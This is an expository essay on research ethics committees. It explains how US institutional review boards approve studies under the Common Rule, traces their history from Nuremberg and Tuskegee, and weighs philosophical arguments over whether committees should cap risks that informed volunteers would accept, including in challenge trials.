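# Research ethics committees as a safeguard beyond individual consent

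## What research ethics committees do and why they were added to consent

A research ethics committee must approve a study on human participants before the study starts. Its members read the protocol, the study's written plan, and judge the study's risks and how the researchers plan to recruit and inform people. In United States law, such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). The country has about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

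Informed consent, the older safeguard, is a competent person's voluntary agreement to take part after a researcher has explained the purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. Committees review studies before researchers invite anyone to join, rejecting some and changing others, so people choose only among studies that a group of strangers found acceptable. People disagree about whether committees should be able to block studies whose risks an informed adult would accept, and much of the disagreement depends on the details of how committees work.

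### One protocol on its way through a board

Suppose a rheumatologist at an American university hospital has a federal grant to test a new arthritis drug against a placebo in 200 patients. Her plan includes monthly blood samples and two biopsies of the tissue lining the knee. She sends the board the protocol, the draft consent form, the recruitment advertisement and a summary of what earlier studies found about the drug.

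The board's office staff usually read the file first. Federal regulations barely cover this stage, beyond requiring that a board have enough staff to support its work. This is when staff catch missing documents or contradictions between the consent form and the protocol, and when the file goes to one of the levels of review described below. The arthritis trial goes to the full board because it tests an investigational drug and carries more than minimal risk.

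At the meeting, the members might ask whether the study needs the second biopsy, or how long patients on the placebo will go without effective treatment. They then vote to approve the protocol, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. If the board refuses, it must give the rheumatologist its reasons in writing and a chance to respond. University officials may still block a study the board has approved, but they may not authorize one without the board's approval.

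Enrolment can begin once the board approves the trial, but the board keeps some control. The rheumatologist must get its agreement before she changes the protocol, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a participant. She must promptly report unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk. The board re-reviews the trial at least once a year, may send someone to observe how she obtains consent, and can suspend or end its approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It does not normally follow the results as they come in. In larger trials, a separate data monitoring committee does this and can recommend stopping the trial.

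### What a board must find before it approves

The rules behind most of this procedure form the Common Rule, the United States regulation (45 CFR 46, Subpart A) that governs federally supported research on people. Section 46.111, as printed in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the regulations, contains the criteria for approval. In plain words, the board must find that:

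- the study has a sound design, exposes participants to no unnecessary risk and, where it can, uses procedures that they are undergoing anyway for their own care;
- the risks that remain are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants, if there are any, and to the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of participants is fair;
- the researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or from a legal representative;
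- they will document that consent, unless the board has properly waived the paperwork;
- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep participants safe;
- where appropriate, it protects privacy and confidentiality;
- it includes extra safeguards if some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, as children and prisoners are.

A study has to meet every criterion that applies to it, so consent cannot make up for a failure to minimise risk or weigh it against benefit. If one biopsy would answer the rheumatologist's scientific question, the second is an unnecessary risk, even if all 200 patients would gladly consent to it. Conversely, a study with trivial risks still needs consent, although a board may waive it under narrow conditions.

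Suppose instead that the science needs both biopsies. They do nothing for the patient's knee, so all their risk is what ethicists call net risk, the part of a procedure's risk to a participant that its expected benefit to that participant does not offset. The drug, by contrast, might help the person who takes it. The Common Rule allows net risk. Its criterion on benefits includes the words "if any", so a board may approve a study that offers participants no benefit, provided the knowledge is important enough. The criteria set no limit on the net risk that a competent adult may bear and give no formula for weighing a participant's risk against knowledge that will mostly help other people, so the board's members have to judge this themselves.

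The regulation is more definite about what counts as a risk. A board should consider only the risks that the research adds, not those of treatment that participants would receive anyway. It should also exclude the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If legislators might use a study of a welfare programme to cut that programme, for example, the board should not count this as a risk. The weighing is therefore uneven, because the importance of the knowledge counts in a study's favour but harm that other people might later do with it does not count against the study. The board's task is to protect the people in the study, and judging wider consequences is left to others.

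### Who sits on a board

An American board has at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but takes no other part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists to advise, but they do not vote.

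The legal minimums are low. At a full meeting, a majority of the members must be present, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A five-member board can therefore meet with three people and approve a study with two votes. The member from outside the institution need not attend. Many boards are much larger, but the law does not require it.

Some review boards are independent, meaning they are outside the institution that runs or sponsors the research. They are usually companies that charge for each review, and they now handle a large share of American drug trials.

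### Exempt, expedited and full review

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living individual from or about whom an investigator obtains information or biological specimens. It expressly excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance and criminal investigation. Some private research also falls outside federal review. GAO gives the example of a privately funded study of a new surgical technique.

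How closely a committee reviews covered research depends largely on whether the study poses more than minimal risk. Minimal risk is no greater than the risk of daily life or of routine physical or psychological examinations.

| Level | Typical studies | Who decides | Yearly re-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research, taste tests, brief harmless tasks such as puzzles | Under federal guidance, someone at the institution other than the investigator; for some studies with identifiable data, a board member also checks the privacy protections | No |
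| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies of a kind on a federal list; minor changes to approved studies | The chair, or one or more experienced members | Generally no under the Common Rule; yes for studies of drugs and devices |
| Full board | Studies with more than minimal risk, including most trials of new drugs | A majority vote at a meeting | Yes, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains |

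In expedited review, a single board member can approve a low-risk study but cannot refuse it. A reviewer who thinks the study should not go ahead has to send it to a meeting of the full board.

### How review came to be added to consent

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 relied on consent and on the experimenter to protect subjects. American judges set it out in their judgment on Nazi physicians who had carried out lethal experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. The first of its ten points calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Code also requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that the scientist in charge stop the experiment if injury or death becomes likely. But the judges left it to the experimenter to apply these limits and did not require anyone else to see the plan.

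In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, showed that the principle of consent had done little to protect patients in the United States. His article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described 22 studies, many of them from leading institutions. In one, physicians injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells". In another, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, although they knew it prevented rheumatic fever. Of the 50 such studies Beecher had first collected, only two mentioned consent in their reports. He did not think better consent forms would solve the problem, because patients who trust a doctor will agree to almost anything the doctor proposes, and he put more faith in conscientious investigators.

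The US Public Health Service had chosen a different remedy a few months earlier. From February 1966, it required institutions seeking its research grants to have a committee of the investigator's colleagues review each study in advance. The committee had to assess the participants' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential benefits. Federally required review thus treated risk and consent as separate questions from the start.

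The Public Health Service was meanwhile running the study that led to a legal requirement for committee review. In 1932 it began recording the course of untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, and the researchers misled the men about what the study was. According to GAO, penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972. In 1969 the Service had asked a largely medical panel whether to continue, and the panel advised it to go on with a study that newspaper readers found indefensible three years later.

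Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions that applied for federal health research money to set up a review board. The health department published its first regulations on human subjects that year.

In nearly all of these scandals, the participants did not agree, or agreed to something that the researchers had misdescribed. The scandals are therefore a strong reason to have outsiders check whether consent is real, but a weaker reason to let them rule out a risk that a well-informed volunteer wants to take, since hardly any of the cases involved such a volunteer. That power needs another justification, such as Beecher's observation that patients defer to their doctors, or a duty that researchers owe to participants regardless of what the participants agree to.

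The Belmont Report, published in 1979 by a national commission created under the National Research Act of 1974, bases research ethics on three principles. Respect for persons leads to informed consent. Beneficence, the obligation to protect people from harm and to make the balance of benefit and harm as good as possible, leads to the assessment of risks and benefits. Justice leads to the fair selection of participants. Because risk assessment has its own principle, a board's duty to limit risk goes beyond checking that a consent form is accurate. The approval criteria in the Common Rule follow the same division.

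The Common Rule dates from 1991, when 15 federal departments and agencies adopted a common text to promote uniformity, according to the notice of its later revision (Federal Register, 2017). Before then, federal agencies had not shared one set of rules. The text stayed almost unchanged for 26 years. *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes how much health research moved during that time from direct contact with participants to the analysis of stored data and specimens.

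The 2017 revision responded to that shift and to complaints about paperwork. It exempted more kinds of research and ended yearly re-review for many minimal-risk studies. It let people give "broad consent" once to future research on their identifiable data or specimens. Consent forms must now open with the key information a person needs to decide. A federally supported study at several American institutions must generally use a single board. The revision kept the criteria on minimising risk and weighing it against benefit.

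### Committees outside the United States

The best-known international standard is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association first adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. It is a statement of professional ethics and has legal force only where a country's law grants it. Like the Common Rule, it requires both informed consent and a committee's approval before research begins. Its test for risk sounds stricter, since the importance of the objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, while an American board has to find only that the risks are "reasonable" in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Researchers must also consider risks to groups as well as individuals, and should avoid or minimise harm to the environment. The committee must be independent enough to resist pressure from researchers and sponsors, and it must include at least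 one member of the general public.

The biggest difference between British and American research ethics committees is who runs them. In Britain, committees that review research in the National Health Service belong to a national system, led in England by a public body called the Health Research Authority, rather than to the university or company proposing the study. British policy has long reserved at least a third of the seats for lay members. Since April 2026, regulations have combined the ethics committee's review of drug trials with the medicines regulator's, so a sponsor makes one application and gets one decision.

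The European Union's regulation on drug trials, which has applied since 2022, separates the review of risk from the review of consent. The countries where a trial would run assess its risks and benefits jointly, led by one of them. Each country then assesses consent, recruitment and payment on its own. A country must refuse the trial if an ethics committee whose opinion is valid nationwide rejects it.

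### The rules in force in late 2026

The revised Common Rule still governs federally supported research in the United States. Researchers have had to comply with most of it since January 2019 and with the single-board requirement since January 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies it, and 19 other departments and agencies follow either the revised or the original version. Separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. The two sets of rules are similar but not identical, and a study such as the arthritis trial, which has federal money and tests a new drug, has to satisfy both.

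Congress told HHS in 2016 to bring its rules on human research and the FDA's into line as far as possible. In September 2022 the FDA proposed rules to do this, including one that would require trials at several sites to use a single review board, but it has not made that requirement final. In the summer of 2026 it still planned to, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a package of clinical trial reforms HHS announced that June. Most of the package is not yet binding, because it consists of proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots.

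The Common Rule may change too. HHS wrote in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering a revision that would exempt more low-risk research and allow more flexible review of very small changes to a protocol. It had not published the text by 20 September 2026, when the blogger Allison Gill attacked the plan. Gill (2026) writes in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS also means to redefine "undue influence", and she expects the change to weaken protection for vulnerable participants. HHS would ordinarily have to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule before boards' duties changed. Until then, boards must apply the criteria set out above.

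## The case for limiting risk before anyone is asked to consent

Those criteria allow a board to refuse a study that competent, well-informed adults would gladly join. The historical scandals do little to justify that power, so its defenders have needed other arguments. Most of these arguments begin with evidence that people who sign consent forms today often do not know what they have agreed to.

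### What trial participants understand

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies in which researchers had questioned trial participants or the parents of children in trials. Across the studies, 75.8% understood that they could withdraw at any time, 67.0% understood the risks and side effects, and 52.1% understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide which treatment each person gets. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Understanding did not improve over the 30 years the studies covered.

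If the arthritis trial described earlier matched these averages, about 66 of its 200 patients would join without understanding the risks, and about 96 without understanding that they would be randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo. Fewer patients would understand the whole arrangement than would understand any one part of it. *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review from 2021, found that only a small minority of patients understood every aspect of what they had consented to.

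Forgetting probably explains some of this. One of the pooled studies questioned 1,789 people about five years after a cholesterol trial. But others questioned participants within hours or days of consent, and the review excluded patients with cognitive deficits, so forgetting can't explain all of it. Better teaching isn't an easy remedy either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, these misunderstandings often persist after researchers try to correct them.

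The surveys measured what people knew, though, and they don't show what those people would have chosen had they known more. A patient who has never understood randomisation might still join after a nurse explains it. So a third of participants may have given defective consent to the risks, but that does not mean a third would have refused.

### Soft paternalism towards a group

Miller and Wertheimer (2007) argue in *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics* that the whole system of review is paternalistic and that bioethicists have failed to see this. They do not offer this as a reason to abolish the system. Much of it, they argue, is soft paternalism, which protects people whose choice is poorly informed or not free. In their example, a man is about to drink from a glass that he does not know contains poison. Someone who knocks it out of his hand restricts his freedom but hardly overrides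 his wishes.

A committee faces a harder problem than someone protecting a particular person, because it must set limits for a future group in which some people will understand the study and others will not. Any limit it sets applies to both. Miller and Wertheimer accept that protecting the members who would choose badly can justify restricting the others if nobody can reliably tell them apart. Prescription laws similarly inconvenience patients who know which drug they need in order to protect people who would poison themselves.

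The case for limiting risk before consent is stronger when the limits take little from well-informed potential participants. They lose nothing worth having when a board removes a biopsy that the science does not need. Refusing a dangerous but valuable study, however, denies them the chance to do something they may care about a great deal. To justify that, the board would need some idea of how many uninformed people it was protecting and from what.

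The premise that nobody can tell the two kinds of volunteer apart is also open to challenge. A researcher could test each volunteer and enrol only those who pass. That would be expensive in a trial with thousands of patients but practical in one with 30 healthy volunteers, and some of the riskiest studies without medical benefit are small. The argument is therefore weaker for the studies where a limit on risk matters most. A defender can answer that a quiz tests recall, and that someone may correctly repeat "one in a thousand" without believing that he could be the one. This seems right, but it is as much a reason to design better tests as to refuse the study.

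A few philosophers go further and defend hard paternalism, which overrides even informed, free choices. *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* defends limits on risk as protection against imprudent decisions as well as uninformed ones, ultimately on grounds of fairness. Hard paternalism would close the gap that testing leaves open, but it gives up the main attraction of soft paternalism, that the person protected would probably agree if he knew the facts.

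### Harm as the committee's first concern

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford and Singapore, argues in *Harm, ethics committees and the gene therapy death* (2001) that committees can give too much weight to consent and too little to minimising harm. He argues that their first responsibility is to ensure that the expected harm of taking part is reasonable. Expected harm combines how bad an injury would be with how likely it is.

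His example is Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder of nitrogen metabolism. Diet and drugs could control his disease. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with about 38 trillion particles of a virus carrying a corrective gene. He was the last of 18 patients and received the most virus particles anyone had been given in a gene therapy trial. He died four days after the injection, probably from an immune reaction. Only 1% of the transferred genes had reached their target cells.

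The choice of patients supports Savulescu's point better than the death does. The researchers had first considered babies with the severe form of the disease, who usually die of it. A bioethicist at their university advised that parents of a dying child could not consent freely, so the researchers chose stable adults, who could. This improved the consent but increased the expected harm, because a baby with a fatal disease has far less to lose from a dangerous experiment than a young man managing well on his diet.

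However, the case does not clearly support giving committees more power, because the trial had passed review and nobody fully understood beforehand how the virus would behave. There was also an ordinary problem with consent, since the form that volunteers signed did not mention that monkeys had died after large doses of related viruses. The death supports Savulescu's view of what reviewers should look at first, but it is unclear whether they would have seen the danger.

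One can also accept his ordering and still ask why the volunteer should not decide what counts as reasonable. Sarah Edwards, Simon Kirchin and Richard Huxtable take this position, arguing that committees are often wrongly paternalistic towards competent adults. Garrard and Dawson, in *What is the role of the research ethics committee?*, reply that this view is unjustified and implausible. They point out that Edwards and her colleagues would still let committees forbid financial inducements. That exception is hard to limit to money. If money can cloud a competent adult's judgement badly enough for a committee to step in, then presumably so can desperation for a cure or deference to a doctor, and both are more common in hospitals than large payments are.

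Garrard and Dawson see the committee as an expert body that weighs several moral considerations together and reaches a consensus on whether a proposal is acceptable. A participant's willingness is one of those considerations and does not automatically outweigh the others. The model describes fairly well what many committees think they are doing, but it does less to explain why a volunteer should accept their verdict. Garrard and Dawson acknowledge in a note that a full treatment of committees' authority would need more space. A toxicologist knows things about a drug that a volunteer does not, but it is less clear what a committee knows about how much risk a stranger should accept for the sake of others.

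### What a researcher may offer

One argument for limiting risk focuses on the person who imposes the risk rather than the person who accepts it, so it does not assume that volunteers choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary laboratory that studies how to help victims of abuse. To produce victims, the investigators physically and emotionally abuse consenting adults for a week. Perfect consent forms would not make this acceptable, and most people's objection has little to do with whether the volunteers understood the forms. The investigators should not treat anyone this way, and a society should not benefit when they do.

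On this view, a committee checks the conduct of researchers, much as a hospital may forbid its surgeons to perform certain operations even if patients request them. *The Role of Research Ethics Committees: Making a Fair Offer*, a 2021 article, describes the committee as something like an overseer acting for society, which ensures that a study is worthwhile before anyone is invited to join. The committee limits what researchers may propose while leaving volunteers free to refuse.

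This also explains why consent cannot justify the unnecessary second biopsy. The rheumatologist has no good reason to take it, so she should not offer to. The argument would hold even if Tam and colleagues had found that participants understood perfectly.

What it lacks is an account of where the limit on researchers comes from. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, try to provide one. They start from the idea that consent is a power to change what other people may do. When a householder invites a guest in, entering the house stops being trespass. But the power has limits. Nobody can make it permissible for others to enslave him by agreeing to it, or to play Russian roulette with his head. Segal and Wendler, who work in the bioethics department of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), offer two explanations and think that both lead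 to roughly the same limits:

- Under what they call the Interest Principle, consent cannot license an act if people are better off without the power to license it. Humans make mistakes, and the power to consent to slavery would expose everyone to a disastrous one while being useful to almost nobody.
- Under the Respect Principle, consent cannot license an act if treating someone as able to license it would be disrespectful. Respect includes taking a person's basic interests seriously, and his interest in controlling his own life is only one of them.

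Segal and Wendler consider an imagined study in which ten adults each face a 50% risk of death, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefits could outweigh the five expected deaths. They hold that the study would still be wrong, because no one has the power to permit it.

The Interest Principle makes human error relevant again, so it is closer to paternalism than it first looks, but it applies to kinds of act rather than to particular choices. Segal and Wendler deny that consent is valid only when the particular choice is good for the person making it, because people could then not make sacrifices or even buy something at a bad price. They also consider people such as rock climbers, who value an activity partly for its danger, and reply that research volunteers are not usually looking for thrills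 and can help others in less dangerous ways. That is plausible for most volunteers, but during an epidemic a healthy 25-year-old might reasonably doubt that any safer act of charity would do as much good.

### Public trust and the need for assurance

David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH, argues for limits on risk partly because harm to a volunteer can affect other people. If someone dies in a study, legislators may cut funding or impose heavier regulation, and other people may become less willing to take part. Savulescu recounts that after Gelsinger's death, the FDA suspended every trial at the institute that had treated him. Even a strict anti-paternalist could accept a limit on these grounds, because it restricts the volunteer for the sake of others.

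Segal and Wendler object that this makes the wrongness of a dangerous study depend on publicity. The same risk could be acceptable in a trial that nobody hears about, or during a war when the public is looking elsewhere. The facts are also in some doubt. *Trust me, I'm a researcher!* discusses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that if people truly distrusted biomedical research, fewer of them would take part, whereas research involving humans has grown. *Compensation for cures*, a 2019 article in favour of paying volunteers well for risky studies, treats a certain scepticism towards medical authorities as healthy. Resnik shows that a bad accident can damage unrelated research, but not how large a risk would have that effect. The public may also react to a death more because of concealment or carelessness than because of the size of the risk.

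Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also starts from trust, but he is less concerned with how the public reacts to accidents than with whether people have good reason for their trust. London (2012), in *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight*, tries to justify review without relying on paternalism, because many critics deny that paternalism has any legitimate role. He does not deny that it has one, and notes that if it does, the case for review is stronger. In the passage quoted in Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the paper, he writes that prior review helps give Americans a "credible social assurance" about tax-funded institutions that exist to advance their health.

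People need assurance because research depends on cooperation among strangers. This resembles the stag hunt, a standard puzzle in game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which is worth more to each of them than a hare caught alone. But a hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase hares gets nothing, so he should join only if he expects enough others to join too. A patient is in a similar position because her blood samples are useful only if the study is sound and many others take part, and she cannot inspect the protocol or the researchers' motives for herself.

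London's notes cite the economist George Akerlof's work on the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices for all of them, which drives the good cars off the market. Research without inspection could suffer in a similar way, with careless investigators harming the reputation of careful ones. By refusing bad studies, a committee protects a reputation that all researchers share and any one of them can damage.

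The argument for limiting risk before consent holds even if every volunteer judges their own interests perfectly, because they cannot tell what they are agreeing to.

But it is not obvious that committees need the power to forbid studies in order to assure patients. A voluntary seal of approval would tell patients which studies had passed inspection, and people willing to take more risk could still join the others. London's best answer is that studies share a reputation, so a death in an unapproved study would probably frighten patients away from approved ones too. The whole argument also assumes that committees inspect studies competently, since approval after a poor inspection would give patients false assurance.

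### When the participant cannot consent, or nobody asks

Some studies enrol people who cannot consent, so their protection has to come mostly from a limit on risk. US federal regulations sort studies involving children by risk and benefit (sections 46.404 to 46.407).

| Section | What a board may approve | Main conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | The researchers seek the child's agreement where the child is able to give it, as in every category | One parent can be enough |
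| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no prospect of direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, through experiences similar to those such children already have | Normally both parents |
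| 46.407 | Nothing on the board's own authority | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and the health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Normally both parents |

The third row contains an absolute limit on risk for children, which adults do not have. If the rheumatologist wanted to take research biopsies from children with arthritis, the parents could not raise that limit, however much they wanted their children to take part.

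The right ceiling on risk is less settled. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) compares four proposed limits for research that offers children no medical benefit: the risks of routine medical examinations, charitable activities, family life and daily life. Binik defends the daily-life limit, arguing that people reasonably trade some safety for the ability to pursue a meaningful life. A committee applying this limit still has to decide whose daily life to use, since researchers should not use the risks a child faces in a dangerous neighbourhood to justify equally risky research.

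Emergencies prevent consent in a different way, because a paramedic treating someone in cardiac arrest cannot stop to explain a trial. FDA regulations let a board approve such a study without consent if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and there is no time to reach a representative. The experimental treatment must also offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers have to consult the communities where the trial will run, announce it publicly and set up an independent data monitoring committee. These duties partly replace the patient's judgement with that of people who might one day need emergency treatment themselves.

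In low-risk studies, researchers could ask people but sometimes do not, for instance when they want to test leftover blood from thousands of patients. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) extended to FDA-regulated studies a waiver that the Common Rule already allowed. Since January 2024, a board may waive consent or change what it includes if it finds and documents that:

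- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information or specimens, they could not practicably use them in a form that hides people's identities;
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- where appropriate, the researchers will give participants relevant information afterwards.

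The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $10.1 million over ten years and save about $1.7 million. It expected the main benefit to come from medical advances that it could not quantify. For patients whose blood is in storage, the board's finding of minimal risk replaces their own consent.

An opponent of paternalism can accept all of these rules, which show that consent cannot be the only safeguard in research. But a limit on risk for toddlers and unconscious patients does not by itself justify one for a healthy adult who has read the protocol carefully. Segal and Wendler infer from the same rules that if people who cannot consent may face a minor increase over minimal risk, consenting adults must be able to accept considerably more, because otherwise those who cannot consent would have no special protection. Nobody has settled how much more risk consenting adults should be able to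 accept.

### Where an upper limit should lie

The question of whether to limit risk before asking for consent is most acute in challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. These trials can test a vaccine's effectiveness faster and with fewer people than trials that wait for natural infections. The volunteers are usually healthy and often get no medical benefit, so almost all of the risk is net risk.

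Challenge trials have a good safety record so far. Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, cite a review of 276 trials between 1980 and 2021 with more than 15,000 participants. It found 24 serious adverse events and no reported deaths or permanent damage. But zero deaths among 15,000 people is statistically compatible with a true risk of up to about 1 in 5,000. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* adds that researchers may have left some later complications unpublished. The trials were also safe partly because committees and researchers chose mild or treatable infections, so the record is a poor guide to the risks of more dangerous ones.

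One way to set a limit is to compare research with other risks that society permits. Resnik proposes that healthy volunteers should not face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues find it unclear how he derived this figure, but note that it is close to an American's lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95. The odds for a single car ride are at most about 1 in 300,000. The limit therefore changes by a factor of about 3,000 depending on whether it is based on the lifetime risk or the risk of one ride, and the idea of "everyday risk" does not determine which to use.

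Living kidney donation looks like a better comparison, because donors accept surgery for someone else's benefit. Segal and Wendler put donors' risk of death at 0.03% to 0.06%, and use it to argue that adults can consent to a kidney biopsy done purely for research. Estimates of the risk of death from a biopsy range from 0.0125% to 0.3%. The highest is five times the highest figure for donation, although the biopsy estimates come from people with kidney disease and healthy volunteers may face less risk. A donor also usually saves a particular person, while a research biopsy contributes a sample to a project that may fail. Resnik's 1% would be far above either risk if the serious harm were death.

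The coronavirus pandemic showed how much such comparisons depend on the risk estimate used. Early critics of challenge trials used a risk of death of about 1 in 3,300. In 2021 the charity 1 Day Sooner put the risk for healthy volunteers at about 1 in 10,000, and by 2025 an estimate for the milder disease of that time was about 1 in 540,000. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, from March 2020, proposed reducing the added risk further by recruiting people who were likely to catch the virus anyway. A committee in the spring of 2020 had to decide without knowing which of these numbers was closest to the true risk.

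Others would set no limit on risk and instead require larger benefits as the risk rises. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues describe one formula under which the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm in high-risk studies must be 1,000*x*² to 1, where *x* is the risk divided by 1%. A study with a 10% risk of death would need a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Segal and Wendler's study, with its 50% risk and five expected deaths, would need an expected benefit of 12.5 million lives saved. Since the study has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it would have to save 125 billion people if it succeeded. A rule with no risk limit can therefore forbid the same studies as a rule that has one, and much of the practical disagreement is about studies with risks between roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

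A committee could also ask the public how much risk to allow. A pair of online surveys found that, at every level of risk, British citizens were less willing than challenge-trial experts to let volunteers take part, but the citizens' answers did not reveal a clear maximum acceptable risk. It would be odd to let experts alone set the limit given this difference, or to let survey respondents overrule a volunteer whose risk they will never share.

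Other people's opinion of a study carries more weight when the study could put them at risk. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* describes an ethics panel that considered a Zika challenge trial in the United States. The panel worried about uncertain benefits and about risks to both volunteers and third parties. Zika can spread through sex and cause severe birth defects, and a volunteer cannot consent on behalf of a future partner or child. A committee can therefore refuse such a trial to protect third parties without being paternalistic.

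International guidance is inconsistent on whether to cap research risk. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences wrote in 2016 that some risks are unjustifiable even when the research is valuable and informed adults would accept them. World Health Organization guidance from 2021 rules out studies that pose serious or irreversible harm, whatever the benefits, but its more recent draft for emergencies weighs risks against benefits and sets no cap. Segal and Wendler do not think moral theory could settle whether the limit should be 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 10,000. They would leave that to the judgement of reasonable people who know the facts, a role that for now falls to the members of whichever committee receives the protocol.

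## The case for leaving risk to the informed volunteer

Edwards, Kirchin and Huxtable argue in a 2004 article that a committee should help make sure consent is genuine and then leave the judgement about risk to the person who will bear it. They ask readers to imagine that Jesse Gelsinger and Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer who died in an asthma experiment in 2001, had understood everything relevant about their studies. They reject the view that would still let a committee exclude both volunteers because of the risk.

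Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues connect this position with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, gives Mill's reasons in *Utilitarianism and research ethics*: people tend to know best and care most about what is good for them, and deciding for oneself is good in itself. Eyal adds that many contemporary followers of Kant also object to forcing choices on adults for their own benefit. Research ethics does this when it forbids investigators to invite willing adults into very risky studies.

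### The argument of 2004

Edwards and her colleagues begin by arguing that volunteers are best placed to judge which risks are reasonable, because weighing a study's value against its dangers depends on a person's circumstances. A mother of young children may owe it to them to avoid a danger that a man with a terminal illness and no dependants could accept with little to lose. A committee reads the protocol before anyone has volunteered, so it cannot know these circumstances. The argument is convincing about how much a risk matters to someone, but less so about how large the risk is. It therefore depends on experts to estimate the risks and on volunteers to believe those estimates.

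The second premise is that committees never assess anyone's competence, because they don't meet the volunteers. The researcher does, and English law at the time gave her a three-stage test of whether a person could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. A committee therefore has no basis for declaring that anyone who accepts a certain risk must be incompetent. Edwards and her colleagues admit that the researcher wants to fill her trial, and suggest that a committee could require a detailed assessment of every participant before especially dangerous research. The committee would still have to decide which studies are that dangerous, but it would require stricter screening instead of refusing them. Bromwich and Rid describe growing support among research ethicists for a similar idea, that standards of consent should be stricter for high-risk research.

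Third, the law already limits the risks people may take with themselves, and committees should add no limits of their own. Edwards and her colleagues accept, for instance, that the law forbids a living person to donate his heart, even to a close relative. They also accept that frequent or terrible deaths among volunteers could damage the public interest. But they deny that it is a committee's job to define that interest, and they doubt that anyone can say in advance how many deaths the public would tolerate.

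A doubt about the committees' authority underlies this case. A state can claim some implied consent from its citizens, who know it exists and elect many of the people who run it. But few people have heard of research ethics committees, and nobody votes for their members. The article discusses electing them, along with the problem that a committee needs knowledgeable people more than popular ones.

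### What would be left for committees to do

Committees would check that the information given to volunteers was complete and understandable, and would protect people who cannot decide for themselves. Edwards and her colleagues would limit committees' power even over unnecessary risk. If the committee thought the rheumatologist's second biopsy pointless, it could tell her so, insist that the information sheet mention the disagreement, and refer the matter to the health authority, but it could not stop her from inviting patients.

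Shaw (2014), in *The right to participate in high-risk research*, argues that boards should never reject a study for being too risky, and should only make sure that participants hear a full explanation of the risks and any benefits. Yet he says in his opening lines, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Lancet Comment* (2014), that boards are entirely right to reject studies that are badly designed, exploit participants or ask an irrelevant question. He objects when boards refuse or alter sound studies to protect people from harm. This narrower position seems better on the second biopsy, because a volunteer who wants to help future patients gains nothing from a procedure that cannot help those patients. But it returns considerable power to the board, since whether a risk is necessary is partly a question about design.

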